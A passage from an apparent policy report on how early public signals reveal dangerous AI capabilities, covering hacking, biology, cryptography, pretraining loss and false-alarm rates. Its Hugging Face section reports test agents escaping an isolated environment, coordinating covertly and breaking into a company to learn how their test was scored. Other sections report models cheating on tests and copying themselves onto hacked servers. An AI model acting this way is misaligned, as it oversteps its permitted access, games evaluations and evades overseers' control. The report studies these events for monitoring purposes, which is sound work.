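Inside information didn't solve the timing problem either. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, said at the launch of Mythos that competitors would need between 6 and 18 months to release a model with similar abilities. Within weeks, AISI found that GPT-5.5 performed at a similar level in its tests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Epoch AI's later comparison put the stronger version of Mythos well ahead, so Graham was less wrong than AISI's result suggests.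 But his shortest estimate still looks too long for the version AISI tested first, even though he knew far more about Mythos than anyone scanning public sources.

Public signs therefore gave fair warning to people who needed to improve their defences over the following year, but they were little help to a testing institute deciding which model to examine in April, or to a bank trying to work out how many weeks it had to prepare. Anthropic provided the useful information for those decisions through private briefings and early access.

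Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos also gave defenders time that the trends hadn't. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that could finish "The Last Ones" at least occasionally, appeared on 16 July, 94 days after AISI's first report on Mythos. K3 was weaker than Mythos overall and on average got less far into the attack. But anyone who read AISI's report in April knew three months before K3's release that a model could carry out the whole simulated attack. That was far more notice than the 18 days between the leak and AISI's assessment.

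## Who knew first in biology, cryptography and model training?

Anyone with access to a model can test how well it hacks, but other dangerous abilities are harder to check from outside. Few people can safely test whether a model helps with virology. Someone who finds a flaw in encryption that is in use has good reason to tell a government before telling the public. A developer can watch a model improve in training for months before any outsider can use it.

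### Virology in the winter of 2024–25

In April 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Much of it covers tacit knowledge, which researchers pick up from experience and rarely write down. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, which had come out less than a week earlier, scored 44% and beat 94% of the experts.

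Specialists had expected this to take years longer. Over the previous winter, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with outstanding records, when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on the test. The typical expert said about 2030, but o3 had already done it by the time the institute published its study in July 2025. The experts also thought this ability would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%.

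Public documents could have corrected them. SecureBio, a non-profit that helped to create the test, had already given OpenAI a set of virology troubleshooting questions, and OpenAI published its models' results on 350 of them in the o1 system card of 5 December 2024. In February 2025 OpenAI warned in another system card that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Anyone who read these cards would have had good reason to doubt a forecast of 2030. But the cards report OpenAI's own formal evaluations, so they are not an independent public source.

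One question about one test can't show that expert forecasts are generally too slow, but AI researchers have had to make similar corrections in their own field. Their median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

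The virology test came before the official testers' results on laboratory troubleshooting but after their results on chemistry and biology knowledge. UK AISI reported in May 2024, 11 months before the virology test, that several models could answer more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. In its trends report of December 2025, eight months after the virology test, AISI reported that models had overtaken PhD-level experts at troubleshooting.

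The government was probably less than eight months behind. The British and American institutes had both tested o1's biological abilities before its release in December 2024, so officials were watching closely and may have seen the same progress in private. Developers had also acted by then. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, and in July OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its "High" rating for biology as a precaution.

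The virology test is better evidence than an ordinary biology exam because it covers troubleshooting, which is part of real laboratory work. But it counts as only a partial capability signal, because written answers don't show that a novice with o3 could complete a dangerous task.

### Virus genomes designed by AI

Public science came first in a different part of biology. In September 2025, Samuel King and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute posted a preprint on complete virus genomes they had designed with AI. They used Evo, a language model trained on DNA instead of text, and started from a small virus that infects bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory.

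The preprint was a capability signal because it included laboratory results. It wasn't a sign of immediate danger, since the viruses infect only bacteria, Evo's developers had left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of its training data, and the work took an expert team with a good laboratory. A scanner would also have had a direction signal about seven months earlier, when many of the same researchers released Evo 2.

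The preprint came first because the developers were academics who wanted to publish their work. AI companies and government institutes mostly test general-purpose chatbots, so there was no official assessment of the model. Scanning may therefore be especially useful for specialised scientific models, which are less likely to be formally evaluated and more likely to come with a paper.

### Claude's attack on HAWK

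Cryptography has a longer record of public results. It begins with HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which browsers use to check that they are connected to the right website. HAWK was a candidate for a new American standard that could withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK.

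Mythos found a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK that nobody had exploited before. For the smallest version, this cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended security, which removed much of HAWK's appeal. Its designers withdrew it the next day.

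The attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person supervising Mythos knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly helped with project management. Anthropic also released code that demonstrates the attack, so outsiders could check it themselves.

Anthropic knew first. It told HAWK's designers in June, and it gave the US government and some companies advance copies of its research. The first public signal was Anthropic's post of 28 July, in which the company described its own tests.

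Anthropic gave several reasons to expect further results. Mythos had also made the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for data, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack works on only seven of the cipher's ten rounds and remains completely impractical. But Anthropic wrote that within a year its models had gone from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. It had already begun to examine other systems, and it asked how researchers should react if a model found a weakness in a system already in use.

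In July, 127 days before the US government's public warning, a careful reader could have concluded that AI companies would test deployed encryption with stronger models and might find a weakness. This was an excellent signal of the direction of the work, but it didn't indicate which system would fail or when.

Checking such findings can take longer than making them. Mythos discovered the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to confirm it. If an outsider had posted the same attack, a government institute would have needed weeks of specialist work to tell whether it was real.

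### Why the factoring records were a poor guide

In September 2026 the website PostQuantum.com reported that someone had used Claude to factor RSA-896, 16 days after the smaller RSA-260 was factored. Both numbers come from a public factoring competition. RSA, one of the main encryption systems on the internet, relies on very large numbers being hard to split into their two prime factors, so a new record sounds alarming.

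The size of the number matters enormously. With the best publicly known method, the work needed to factor a number N grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The exponent is about 56.7 for an 896-bit number and about 81.0 for the 2,048-bit numbers common in RSA today. The difference is 24.3, so the larger number takes about e^24.3, or some 35 billion, times as much work. The formula leaves out smaller terms, but the estimate is accurate enough to show that RSA-896 was no evidence of a break in everyday RSA, which would require a fundamentally better method.

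### Rumours that pointed to the wrong flaw

By late November many people believed that an AI company had found such a method. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* lists the clues: vague social media posts by employees, researchers who claimed to have seen the findings, and alarmed talk among cryptographers. Pearl's *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that he had heard "many, many rumors" that one or both leading labs had a fast factoring algorithm. Twenty-one cryptographers formed an emergency group in case the rumors were true.

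A scanner could easily have mistaken the posts about this rumour for a lot of independent evidence. Aaronson trusted what he had heard but hadn't seen the work, and the rumour had no named source. If a few people with private briefings started it, hundreds of posts might add nothing to what those people had said.

One group, America 2.0, did try to grade the evidence in public. Its draft tracking page, *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), rated the claim "Low" on 28 November. The next grade, "Mixed", required a published method or a statement from a lab, and by that standard the rating was correct. But companies that find a dangerous flaw will avoid publishing the method, so a tracker with this rule can hardly ever give an early warning and is better suited to stopping false stories.

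Two days later the rumours seemed to have an innocent explanation. Charles Hoskinson, one of many cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, had posted a hash of the title of a forthcoming paper. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Nobody can turn it back into the text directly, but anyone can hash a guess and see whether the codes match. Aaronson (2026) describes in *Now It Can Be Told* how Michael DeBono used AI models to generate plausible titles until one matched. DeBono thus learned the subject of the research from public sources before Anthropic released it, but the lead was very short because Anthropic published the papers that same day, 30 November.

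The title concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind the new encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's AI had found a theoretical quantum attack on some of the problems those standards rely on. The attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, and Aaronson expected it to be impractical even then. Pearl concluded that the rumours had probably come from these papers, and that the danger had been exaggerated.

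### The NSA's haste

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to the new standards. The appeal followed private warnings from AI companies, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026). In a joint statement quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA and two other agencies played down the risk to the public, saying that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

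Tangermann (2026) observed in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* that the appeal revived speculation, which the lattice papers had seemed to end. The agencies named no broken system, but the NSA had to tell people what to replace, and its instructions revealed a good deal.

That same day, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Elliptic curves are another common basis for encryption and digital signatures. The list of systems the NSA asked operators to find and replace included the popular 256-bit curves but not RSA. As a stopgap, the agency accepted RSA or a larger, 384-bit curve. It also allowed a widely available method that combines old and new encryption, although it had previously advised against such combinations. Valsorda took this as a sign of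 how rushed the agency was.

The mathematics helps to explain why a larger curve could still be acceptable. A user's private key is a secret number k, and the public key is the point

Q = kP

where P is a fixed point on the curve and kP means P added to itself k times. Computing Q from k is easy. With the best general method known to the public, recovering k from Q takes about √n steps, where n is the number of points in use. That is about 2¹²⁸ steps for a 256-bit curve and 2¹⁹² for a 384-bit one.

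Suppose, for illustration, that a new attack needed only the fourth root of n. Breaking the smaller curve would then take 2⁶⁴ steps, which a rich government could manage. Breaking the larger one would take 2⁹⁶, about four billion times as many. An organisation that knew of such an attack might well give the advice the NSA gave.

The inclusion of the 256-bit curves on the NSA's list was weaker evidence than it looked. The NSA described the list as algorithms missing from its approved sets, which already left out those curves, so they would probably have been listed even if nobody had found anything new. The agency's haste and change of policy were better clues.

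Unlike Valsorda, Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been privately briefed, and he gave broader advice. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him as saying that people should assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. However, his advice may have been broader because he was keeping the details vague or simply being cautious.

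On 7 December the press reported that Valsorda's guess had been close. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) summarises a New York Times story in which unnamed sources said that Anthropic had found a flaw in elliptic curve cryptography in October and OpenAI had largely reproduced it in November. Neither company has confirmed the target.

| Public evidence in 2026 | What a reader might have inferred | How the inference held up |
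|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK, 28 July | AI may soon find flaws in encryption that people use | Right |
| RSA-896 factored, September | Everyday RSA is close to breaking | Unsupported |
| Rumours, late November | An AI company can factor large numbers quickly | Unsupported |
| Lattice papers, 30 November | The rumours were only about a theoretical result | Too reassuring |
| NSA appeal, 2 December | 256-bit elliptic curves are weak | Supported by unnamed sources |

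### How long the government had known

Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 5 December. According to Anthropic (2026), the companies had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, reported them promptly to the US government, and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the new American standards. The companies are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery private.

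If the reported October date is right, Anthropic made its discovery 32 to 62 days before the NSA's appeal. The government would have known for most of that time if the report was as prompt as the companies say. Aaronson's blog post of 25 November, which brought the rumours to a wide audience, came seven days before the appeal.

Those seven days would have been of little use to a company that acted on the rumour. A company that believed in fast factoring might have rushed to replace RSA with elliptic curves, which was probably the worst thing to do. The direction signal from July was more useful because it justified moving early to the new standards without guessing which old system would fail.

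The NSA's appeal confirmed that a problem existed, but it wasn't a formal evaluation of any model. The companies had done the testing themselves before release, and the public learned of it only because the government wanted people to change their systems. Valsorda's work therefore shows what an expert can learn from a cautious official statement, and it informed readers five days before the press did, but it doesn't show that an outsider could have found the weakness first.

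### A sudden improvement in pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in huge amounts of text. Developers measure progress by the loss,

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where N is the number of tokens in a test text and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. The perplexity, e^L, is easier to picture. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain on average as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

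On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its own record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, using its internal code as the test text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from these figures that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Nine months at the new pace would bring more progress than five years at the old one.

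Developers would normally expect the opposite. Under a standard scaling law,

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the computing power used in training, E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes, and A and α are constants. Take α = 0.05, and suppose that a developer uses four times as much computing power every year. The removable part of the loss then shrinks by about 6.7% a year. If it starts at 1, it falls by 0.067 in the first year, 0.062 in the second and 0.058 in the third. A sevenfold acceleration means that something else changed, such as the training method, the data or the rate at which computing power grew.

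This is a strong candidate for a capability jump by the definition used, but a lower loss isn't itself a dangerous ability. It indicates that later models will probably be better at many things, but not which ones. Private code is a good test text because earlier models can't have memorised it from the internet. But if AI systems wrote much of the newer code, models might predict it more easily than code written by people.

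Outsiders could see some effects of faster progress before OpenAI published. By April, Anthropic's overall capability index was already rising faster than before, and The Information describes a "drumbeat of math breakthroughs" from OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn. From this, outsiders could reasonably suspect that unreleased models were improving quickly. They couldn't tell whether pretraining was responsible, because better training on problems with checkable answers, or longer reasoning, might produce the same results.

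An outsider couldn't have measured the loss directly either, because OpenAI's leading models are closed and its newest ones weren't available at all. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read the probability it gives to each token and calculate its loss on a new text. A scanner could do this every month for Chinese open-weight models, and a sudden fall in loss would be worth investigating, but that would have shown nothing about OpenAI.

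OpenAI must have seen the improvement as it happened, since developers track loss throughout training. It may have needed several models to recognise a new trend, so it knew between a few weeks and most of a year before the public did. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI told the government earlier.

Sarma and colleagues anticipated this problem in a related area. They wanted companies to measure how far AI is speeding up AI research, and judged that outsiders inferring this from indirect signals would be "far less reliable". This is an expert judgement, not a measured result, but the loss record fits it well. They also expected competition and possible regulation to make individual companies reluctant to share such figures. OpenAI did share its loss record, which let METR check OpenAI's conclusions in a useful independent analysis before the end of the month, but METR still depended on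 OpenAI for the data.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 the first public warning came from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, after two OpenAI models attacked it. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of the models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) describes how the models found previously unknown software flaws, moved across OpenAI's network until they reached a computer with internet access, and then broke into Hugging Face. They got in with stolen passwords and more unknown flaws, and no person had told them to do it.

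Hugging Face detected the attack and described it publicly. OpenAI apparently didn't know its own models were responsible until it saw that description, about a week after the break-in. It disclosed its role on 21 July. A month later, OpenAI said in a report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This suggests that nobody acted in time on warning signs inside the company.

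For once, an outside organisation seems to have discovered something important about an unreleased model before the developer did. But Hugging Face found it through private records of an attack on its own computers, not through public sources. A scanner who read its account could have learned that AI agents had carried out a complete break-in at most several days before OpenAI disclosed it, and presumably couldn't have known whose agents they were.

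METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents, each a separate running copy of a model, had communicated through a message board that they weren't supposed to have, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to early accounts, including CNAS's, the models were trying to steal the answers to their test. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. METR's account is probably better on this point, since METR had more time and examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning.

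Hugging Face could see that an AI system had attacked it, but METR found that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had cooperated. Only someone with access to OpenAI's records could have discovered this.

The attack mostly confirmed a known ability, since Mythos had already completed simulated attacks on company networks in April. The surprise was that models would attack a real company without being told to. CNAS reports two findings that models cheat on tests, but neither is clearly an early warning. METR found cheating in at least one in six successful runs on its hardest tasks, but CNAS doesn't date that result. UK AISI found in July, possibly after the break-in, that every leading model it tested cheated or tried to.

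Luck also played a part in how quickly the public heard, because if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, there would have been no outside victim to publish anything. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, argues that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm others than incidents confined to their own systems. An OpenAI employee told *TIME* that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while".

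### The cases side by side

Several of these cases never had an official assessment, so their lead times are measured to the closest substitute, listed in the fourth column. The table includes Claude Mythos, DeepSeek V4 and reasoning models for comparison. Most of the longest lead times occur where the early sign showed only that a model existed, or where official testers started late.

| Case | First public signal and its grade | Who knew privately | Official or independent assessment | Lead time |
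|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Virology Capabilities Test, April 2025: partial capability | OpenAI, from similar questions, which it had reported in December 2024 | UK AISI, December 2025 | About 8 months |
| AI-designed virus genomes | Preprint, September 2025: capability | The researchers | None | None |
| HAWK | Anthropic's post, 28 July 2026: capability | HAWK's designers from June; US government before publication | Designers withdrew HAWK, 29 July | 1 day |
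| Flaws in deployed encryption | Aaronson's post on the rumours, 25 November 2026: direction, with the wrong target | Anthropic from October (reported); US government soon after | NSA appeal, 2 December | 7 days |
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI's post, 22 November 2026: direction | OpenAI, during training | METR, later that month | 8 days at most, using OpenAI's data |
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face's account, July 2026: capability | Hugging Face; apparently not OpenAI | METR, August | At least 11 days |
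| Claude Mythos | Leaked draft, 26 March 2026: existence | Anthropic from February; US officials by 10 March (reported) | UK AISI, 13 April | 18 days, or 6 from the first capability signal |
| DeepSeek V4 | Press report, 9 January 2026: existence | DeepSeek | CAISI, 1 May | 112 days, or 7 from the first published scores |
| Reasoning models | Papers from 2022: direction; o1 results, 12 September 2024: capability | OpenAI | OpenAI's system card for o1, same day; CAISI on R1, 30 September 2025 | None for o1's capability; 314 days for R1 |

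## How many false alarms does scanning produce?

Most of the cases in that comparison were included because something real happened, so we can't use them to estimate how often a scanner would raise a false alarm. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI. An invented example shows why false alarms will probably outnumber true ones.

### Why rare events defeat good filters

Suppose a scanner collects 10,000 items a year, including preprints, posts, code changes and model launches. Five of them are real signs of a dangerous capability jump. A filter catches 80% of the real signs and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It therefore raises 4 true alarms and about 100 false ones, and its precision is

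4 / (4 + 100) ≈ 4%

The filter is right about 99% of the harmless items, but there are about 2,000 of those for each real sign.

An analyst then spends half a day on each alarm and keeps 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 3.6 true alarms and 5 false ones, so precision rises to about 42%. Recall falls from 80% to 72% because the analyst throws out one true alarm in ten.

In general, each check changes the odds that an item is real:

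new odds = old odds × (share of true items kept / share of false items kept)

The odds start at about 1 to 2,000. The filter multiplies them by 80 and the analyst by 18, which brings them to 0.72 to 1, or a precision of 42%. But the analyst's check works only if the analyst has new information. If the analyst only confirms that a second website carries the same story, true and false alarms will pass about equally often, and precision will stay at about 4%.

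There may be fewer than five real signs a year. If so, precision falls sharply, even with an equally good filter and analyst.

| Real signs among 10,000 items | Precision after the filter | Precision after the analyst | False alarms left per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 a year | 4% | 42% | 5 |
| 1 a year | 0.8% | 13% | 5 |
| 1 every five years | 0.2% | 3% | 5 |

These numbers are hypothetical but plausible. The worst of the disease surveillance systems had a precision of 3%, and the study of posts on X found one distinct incident per 4,860 posts.

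### Eight days to find a bug

On 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a preprint describing a fast quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, the kind that most of NIST's new encryption methods rely on. Chen's work did not involve AI, but AI companies now produce cryptographic results too, and a scanner would find those just as hard to judge.

The encryption methods hide a secret list of numbers s in an equation of the form

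y = As + e (mod q)

where A and y are public, e is a list of small random errors, and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by q. Chen (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, wrote that he had not broken NIST's candidates. Even with small errors, his algorithm needed q to be at least roughly n², where n measures the length of the secret. In the smallest version of Kyber, one of the methods NIST had chosen, n is 512, so n² is 262,144. Kyber's q is only 3,329.

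People worried anyway. The same day, user D P asked on NIST's cryptography forum how much of a risk the algorithm posed. The next morning, another member pointed out that in Dilithium, a signature method, q is larger than n². A third replied that the algorithm still couldn't break Dilithium once the constants and logarithms missing from this rough comparison were included. A fourth suggested checking whether the algorithm was correct before working out what it would break.

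Checking took specialists more than a week. From 15 to 17 April, the cryptographer Nigel Smart worked through the consequences for four kinds of encryption. His *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* (2024) describes two apparent problems with the algorithm's conditions, which he partly resolved by writing to Chen. Another researcher posted a preprint about a supposed bug, and Chen replied that it wasn't a real obstacle. A week after Chen's post, Aaronson (2024) reported in *That IACR preprint* that none of the leading experts was ready to give a verdict.

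On 18 April, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a bug in the last of the algorithm's nine steps. Chen couldn't fix it and withdrew his main claim that day, according to a note quoted in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (Schneier, 2024).

A sceptic could have guessed this outcome from earlier attempts. Schneier, a security expert, had passed on a reader's warning that previous algorithms of this kind had turned out to be wrong or to work only in special cases. One from 2016 had lasted about a day. But Chen's bug showed only that his own algorithm didn't work, and the same reasoning would have misled a sceptic in November 2026, when Anthropic's AI found a theoretical quantum attack on some lattice problems.

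### A model that fell short of its scores

Reflection 70B was much easier to check because anyone could download it. In early September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced it as "the world's top open-source model" and said he had built it from Meta's Llama 3.1. If the scores he reported had been right, a tiny company would have brought open-weight models close to the best closed ones, which is the kind of jump scanning is meant to detect.

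Within two days the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that the model scored no better than the older Llama 3 on a broad knowledge test, and worse than Llama 3.1, according to VentureBeat (2024). Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave the firm access to a private version. That version did better, but not as well as he had claimed, and the testers couldn't verify which model they were using. Shumer apologised on 10 September. He later acknowledged that the model hadn't achieved the scores he first reported, according to The Decoder (2024).

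The following month Sahil Chaudhary, who had supplied the training data, released his files and blamed a bug in the scoring code. His corrected figures, published by VentureBeat (2024), lowered one mathematics score from 79.7% to 70.8% and another from 99.2% to 95.2%, but raised the knowledge score slightly. Some users suspected that the private version had been passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude, which Chaudhary denied. One Reddit user objected that he could have spent the month training a new model to fit his story, so the files didn't settle the question.

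Established developers' scores are usually more reliable than this. Epoch AI compared developers' own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with its own. For seven models, including Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, the two differed by at most 2.8 percentage points, and chance could explain every difference. This comparison covers only one benchmark, and DeepSeek's V4 scores were flattering mainly because of the tests the company chose. Still, a scanner should treat scores from large developers and unknown start-ups as different kinds of evidence.

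### Models told to copy themselves

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, December 2024) reported that two open-weight models had copied themselves. The team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave each model access to a computer and to its own files, and told it to "replicate yourself". A trial succeeded if a separate copy was running at the end and nobody had helped. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 in five of ten.

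The dispute was about what these results meant. Colbourn (2024) shared the preprint on the Effective Altruism Forum on 10 December. The next day, Joseph Miller replied that the system had only copied some files and run a script on a machine it could already use. He added that to spread like a virus, it would have to pay for other computers or break into them. Someone else pointed out that ordinary computer viruses have long copied themselves.

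Miller's criticism took a day to appear, but many people never saw it. 47 days later, on 27 January 2025, eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?* (2025) still reported that AI had crossed a critical red line.

RepliBench, the set of tests behind AISI's self-replication figures, includes many of the steps the Fudan experiment left out. It covers obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing the model there and keeping it running. One task requires the model to pass the identity checks used by financial services, and another requires it to buy computing power from a cloud company. The rise from under 5% to over 60% comes from 11 of the 20 tasks. AISI found that in summer 2025 the best models could do simplified versions of the early steps but struggled with the later ones, and judged the models unlikely to succeed in the real world.

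The Fudan team's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), argues that earlier evaluations tested separate skills, while theirs was the first to test the whole process. This is a reasonable reply, because a model might pass a test of each skill and still fail to combine them. But the team's version of the process was far easier than spreading across the internet would be.

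A harder version became possible 17 months later. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had models break into a deliberately vulnerable test server and set up a working copy of an open-weight model there. The best open-weight model succeeded in 33% of the attempts it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, compared with 6% for Opus 4, which was nine months older. The servers had easily exploited flaws and no defences, so this still isn't evidence that a model could spread widely.

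Whether the Fudan alarm was false therefore depends on how a scanner worded it. In December 2024 it was true that "models can copy their own files when told to", but not that "AI can spread by itself", and even in 2026 there was evidence for the second claim only under easy conditions. A log entry reading only "self-replication" would be too vague to mark right or wrong.

### Two cases from 2026

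The closest thing to a false alarm about a dangerous ability in 2026 was a rumour in November that an AI company could factor large numbers quickly. A week after the rumour reached a wide audience, the NSA accepted RSA as a stopgap, which was strong evidence against the rumour. But anyone who dismissed it completely would have missed the real weakness that the companies had found in deployed encryption.

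A large release of AI-written papers could also overwhelm a scanning team. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts on 372 problems and withdrew three of them for errors in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Three in 722 is a low error rate, though one day was only long enough to catch the first errors. Mathematics isn't dangerous in itself, but if a similar batch covered software flaws, one analyst spending half a day on each manuscript would need well over a year to check them all.

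### What causes false alarms

| Alarm | Time to refutation | Who refuted it | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen's lattice algorithm, April 2024 | 8 days | Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick | Honest error |
| Reflection 70B, September 2024 | Up to 2 days | Artificial Analysis | Rushed marketing and a scoring bug; some users suspected deception |
| Self-replication "red line", December 2024 | 1 day after reaching the forum | Forum members, and later AISI's tests | Weak baseline |
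| Three of OpenAI's manuscripts, October 2026 | Under 1 day | OpenAI withdrew them | Errors in the papers |
| Fast factoring, November 2026 | 7 days | The NSA, indirectly | Repetition of an unsourced rumour |

Critics of AI companies most often blame false alarms on marketing. Gebru and Bender (2026), in an opinion piece for *MIT Technology Review*, argue that companies and the press spent months exaggerating AI's achievements in finding software flaws and in mathematics. They attribute the hacking incidents to failures of basic security. However, AISI's tests confirmed that Claude Mythos was a big advance in hacking, so a company's commercial motive is a reason to test its claims rather than dismiss them.

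A weak baseline is harder to notice because every number in the paper may be correct. The Fudan team compared its models with the low risk ratings OpenAI and Google had published for their own models. Comparing them with a short script that copies the same files would have been more useful. The equivalent mistake in biology is to run an uplift study without an internet-only group.

None of the five cases is a proven deception, but that may only be because good deceptions are hard to prove. Xi's fake GLM model got past a careful technical check, and a rival company or hostile government could put much more effort into a fake than Xi did.

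### Cheap checks

The quickest check is to read the original source. Anyone who reached the third page of Chen's preprint would have known that he didn't claim to have broken NIST's candidates. Comparing a result with what a simple program could do takes little longer, and would have shown that the Fudan claim was less significant than it sounded.

Reproducing a result takes more work but gives stronger evidence. For an open-weight model it may take a day or two, as with Reflection 70B. Testers should run the published weights themselves, since a company can serve a different model through a private API. Outsiders can repeat a test on a closed model only if the developer gives them access, and they can't check a leaked score for an unreleased model at all.

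Held-out tests, such as CAISI's PortBench, use questions that the developer hasn't seen. A scanning team could write 50 new questions and keep them offline, though a test that small would detect only large discrepancies. If a model's true score is 70%, its measured score could easily fall anywhere between about 57% and 83% by chance.

Looking for independent sources takes almost no effort, but analysts have to count the separate origins of a claim instead of the posts that repeat it, as with the factoring rumour. Two laboratories that separately get the same result are much better evidence than many posts that trace back to one source.

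Quick checks wouldn't have caught Chen's error. Finding it took people who understood a long, unfamiliar quantum algorithm, and for a week they couldn't tell whether the algorithm was correct.

Negative results can also become outdated. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 newer models. By September 2026, 44% of the original effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Most of those that disappeared were errors that newer models no longer make, such as miscounting letters or inventing references. Analysts who reject an alarm because they believe models lack the capability should therefore reconsider it when a new generation of models comes out.

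### The cost of each mistake

A false alarm mainly costs experts' time, while a missed one can leave hospitals and banks unprepared for an attack. This difference is the basis for the best defence of scanning, which is that a warning that only triggers a test can afford to be wrong most of the time. A test is worth running if

p > C / B

where p is the chance that the alarm is true, C is the cost of the test and B is the value of finding out early. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that a test costs $20,000 and early knowledge of a real danger is worth $5 million. Then any alarm with more than a 0.4% chance of being true deserves a test. The filter in the first example easily passes with its 4%, and it would still pass with only one real sign a year.

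On these figures, the analyst's second check loses slightly more than it saves. Testing all 104 alarms would cost about $2.1 million and find four real dangers. If the analyst's half-days cost $500 each, checking every alarm and then testing the 8.6 that remain would cost about $220,000, or $1.9 million less. But the analyst would dismiss 0.4 real dangers a year, a loss of $2 million. It would be slightly better to test every alarm and have the analyst decide which to test first.

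This argument's weakness is that testers are scarcer than money. If each test takes a week, 104 alarms would occupy two teams all year. CAISI had completed a little over 40 evaluations in total by May 2026. An institute of that size has to reject most alarms, so it needs the analyst's 42% precision and has to accept that it will sometimes reject a real danger.

Stronger responses need better evidence. If a public warning would lead companies to spend $2 million on emergency changes, the same formula requires a 40% chance that the alarm is true, which even the analyst's 42% barely exceeds. The factoring rumour, for example, justified further checks but not rushing to change encryption.

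Low precision is also hard on the people who run the tests. At 4% precision, a team that tests one alarm a week has about a 31% chance of finding nothing in its first 30 weeks, even if the scanning works as intended. Its managers might well conclude that the project had failed and close it. A hostile company could make this worse by planting false signals, each of which might take the testers a week to check.

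## How can a public signal lead to a test in time?

An institute that receives more alarms than it can check needs a routine for handling them. An analyst first decides which alarms deserve attention, a step called triage. Someone then tries to reproduce the claimed result. If that works, testers run an evaluation of that specific ability, and an official with the power to act decides how to respond.

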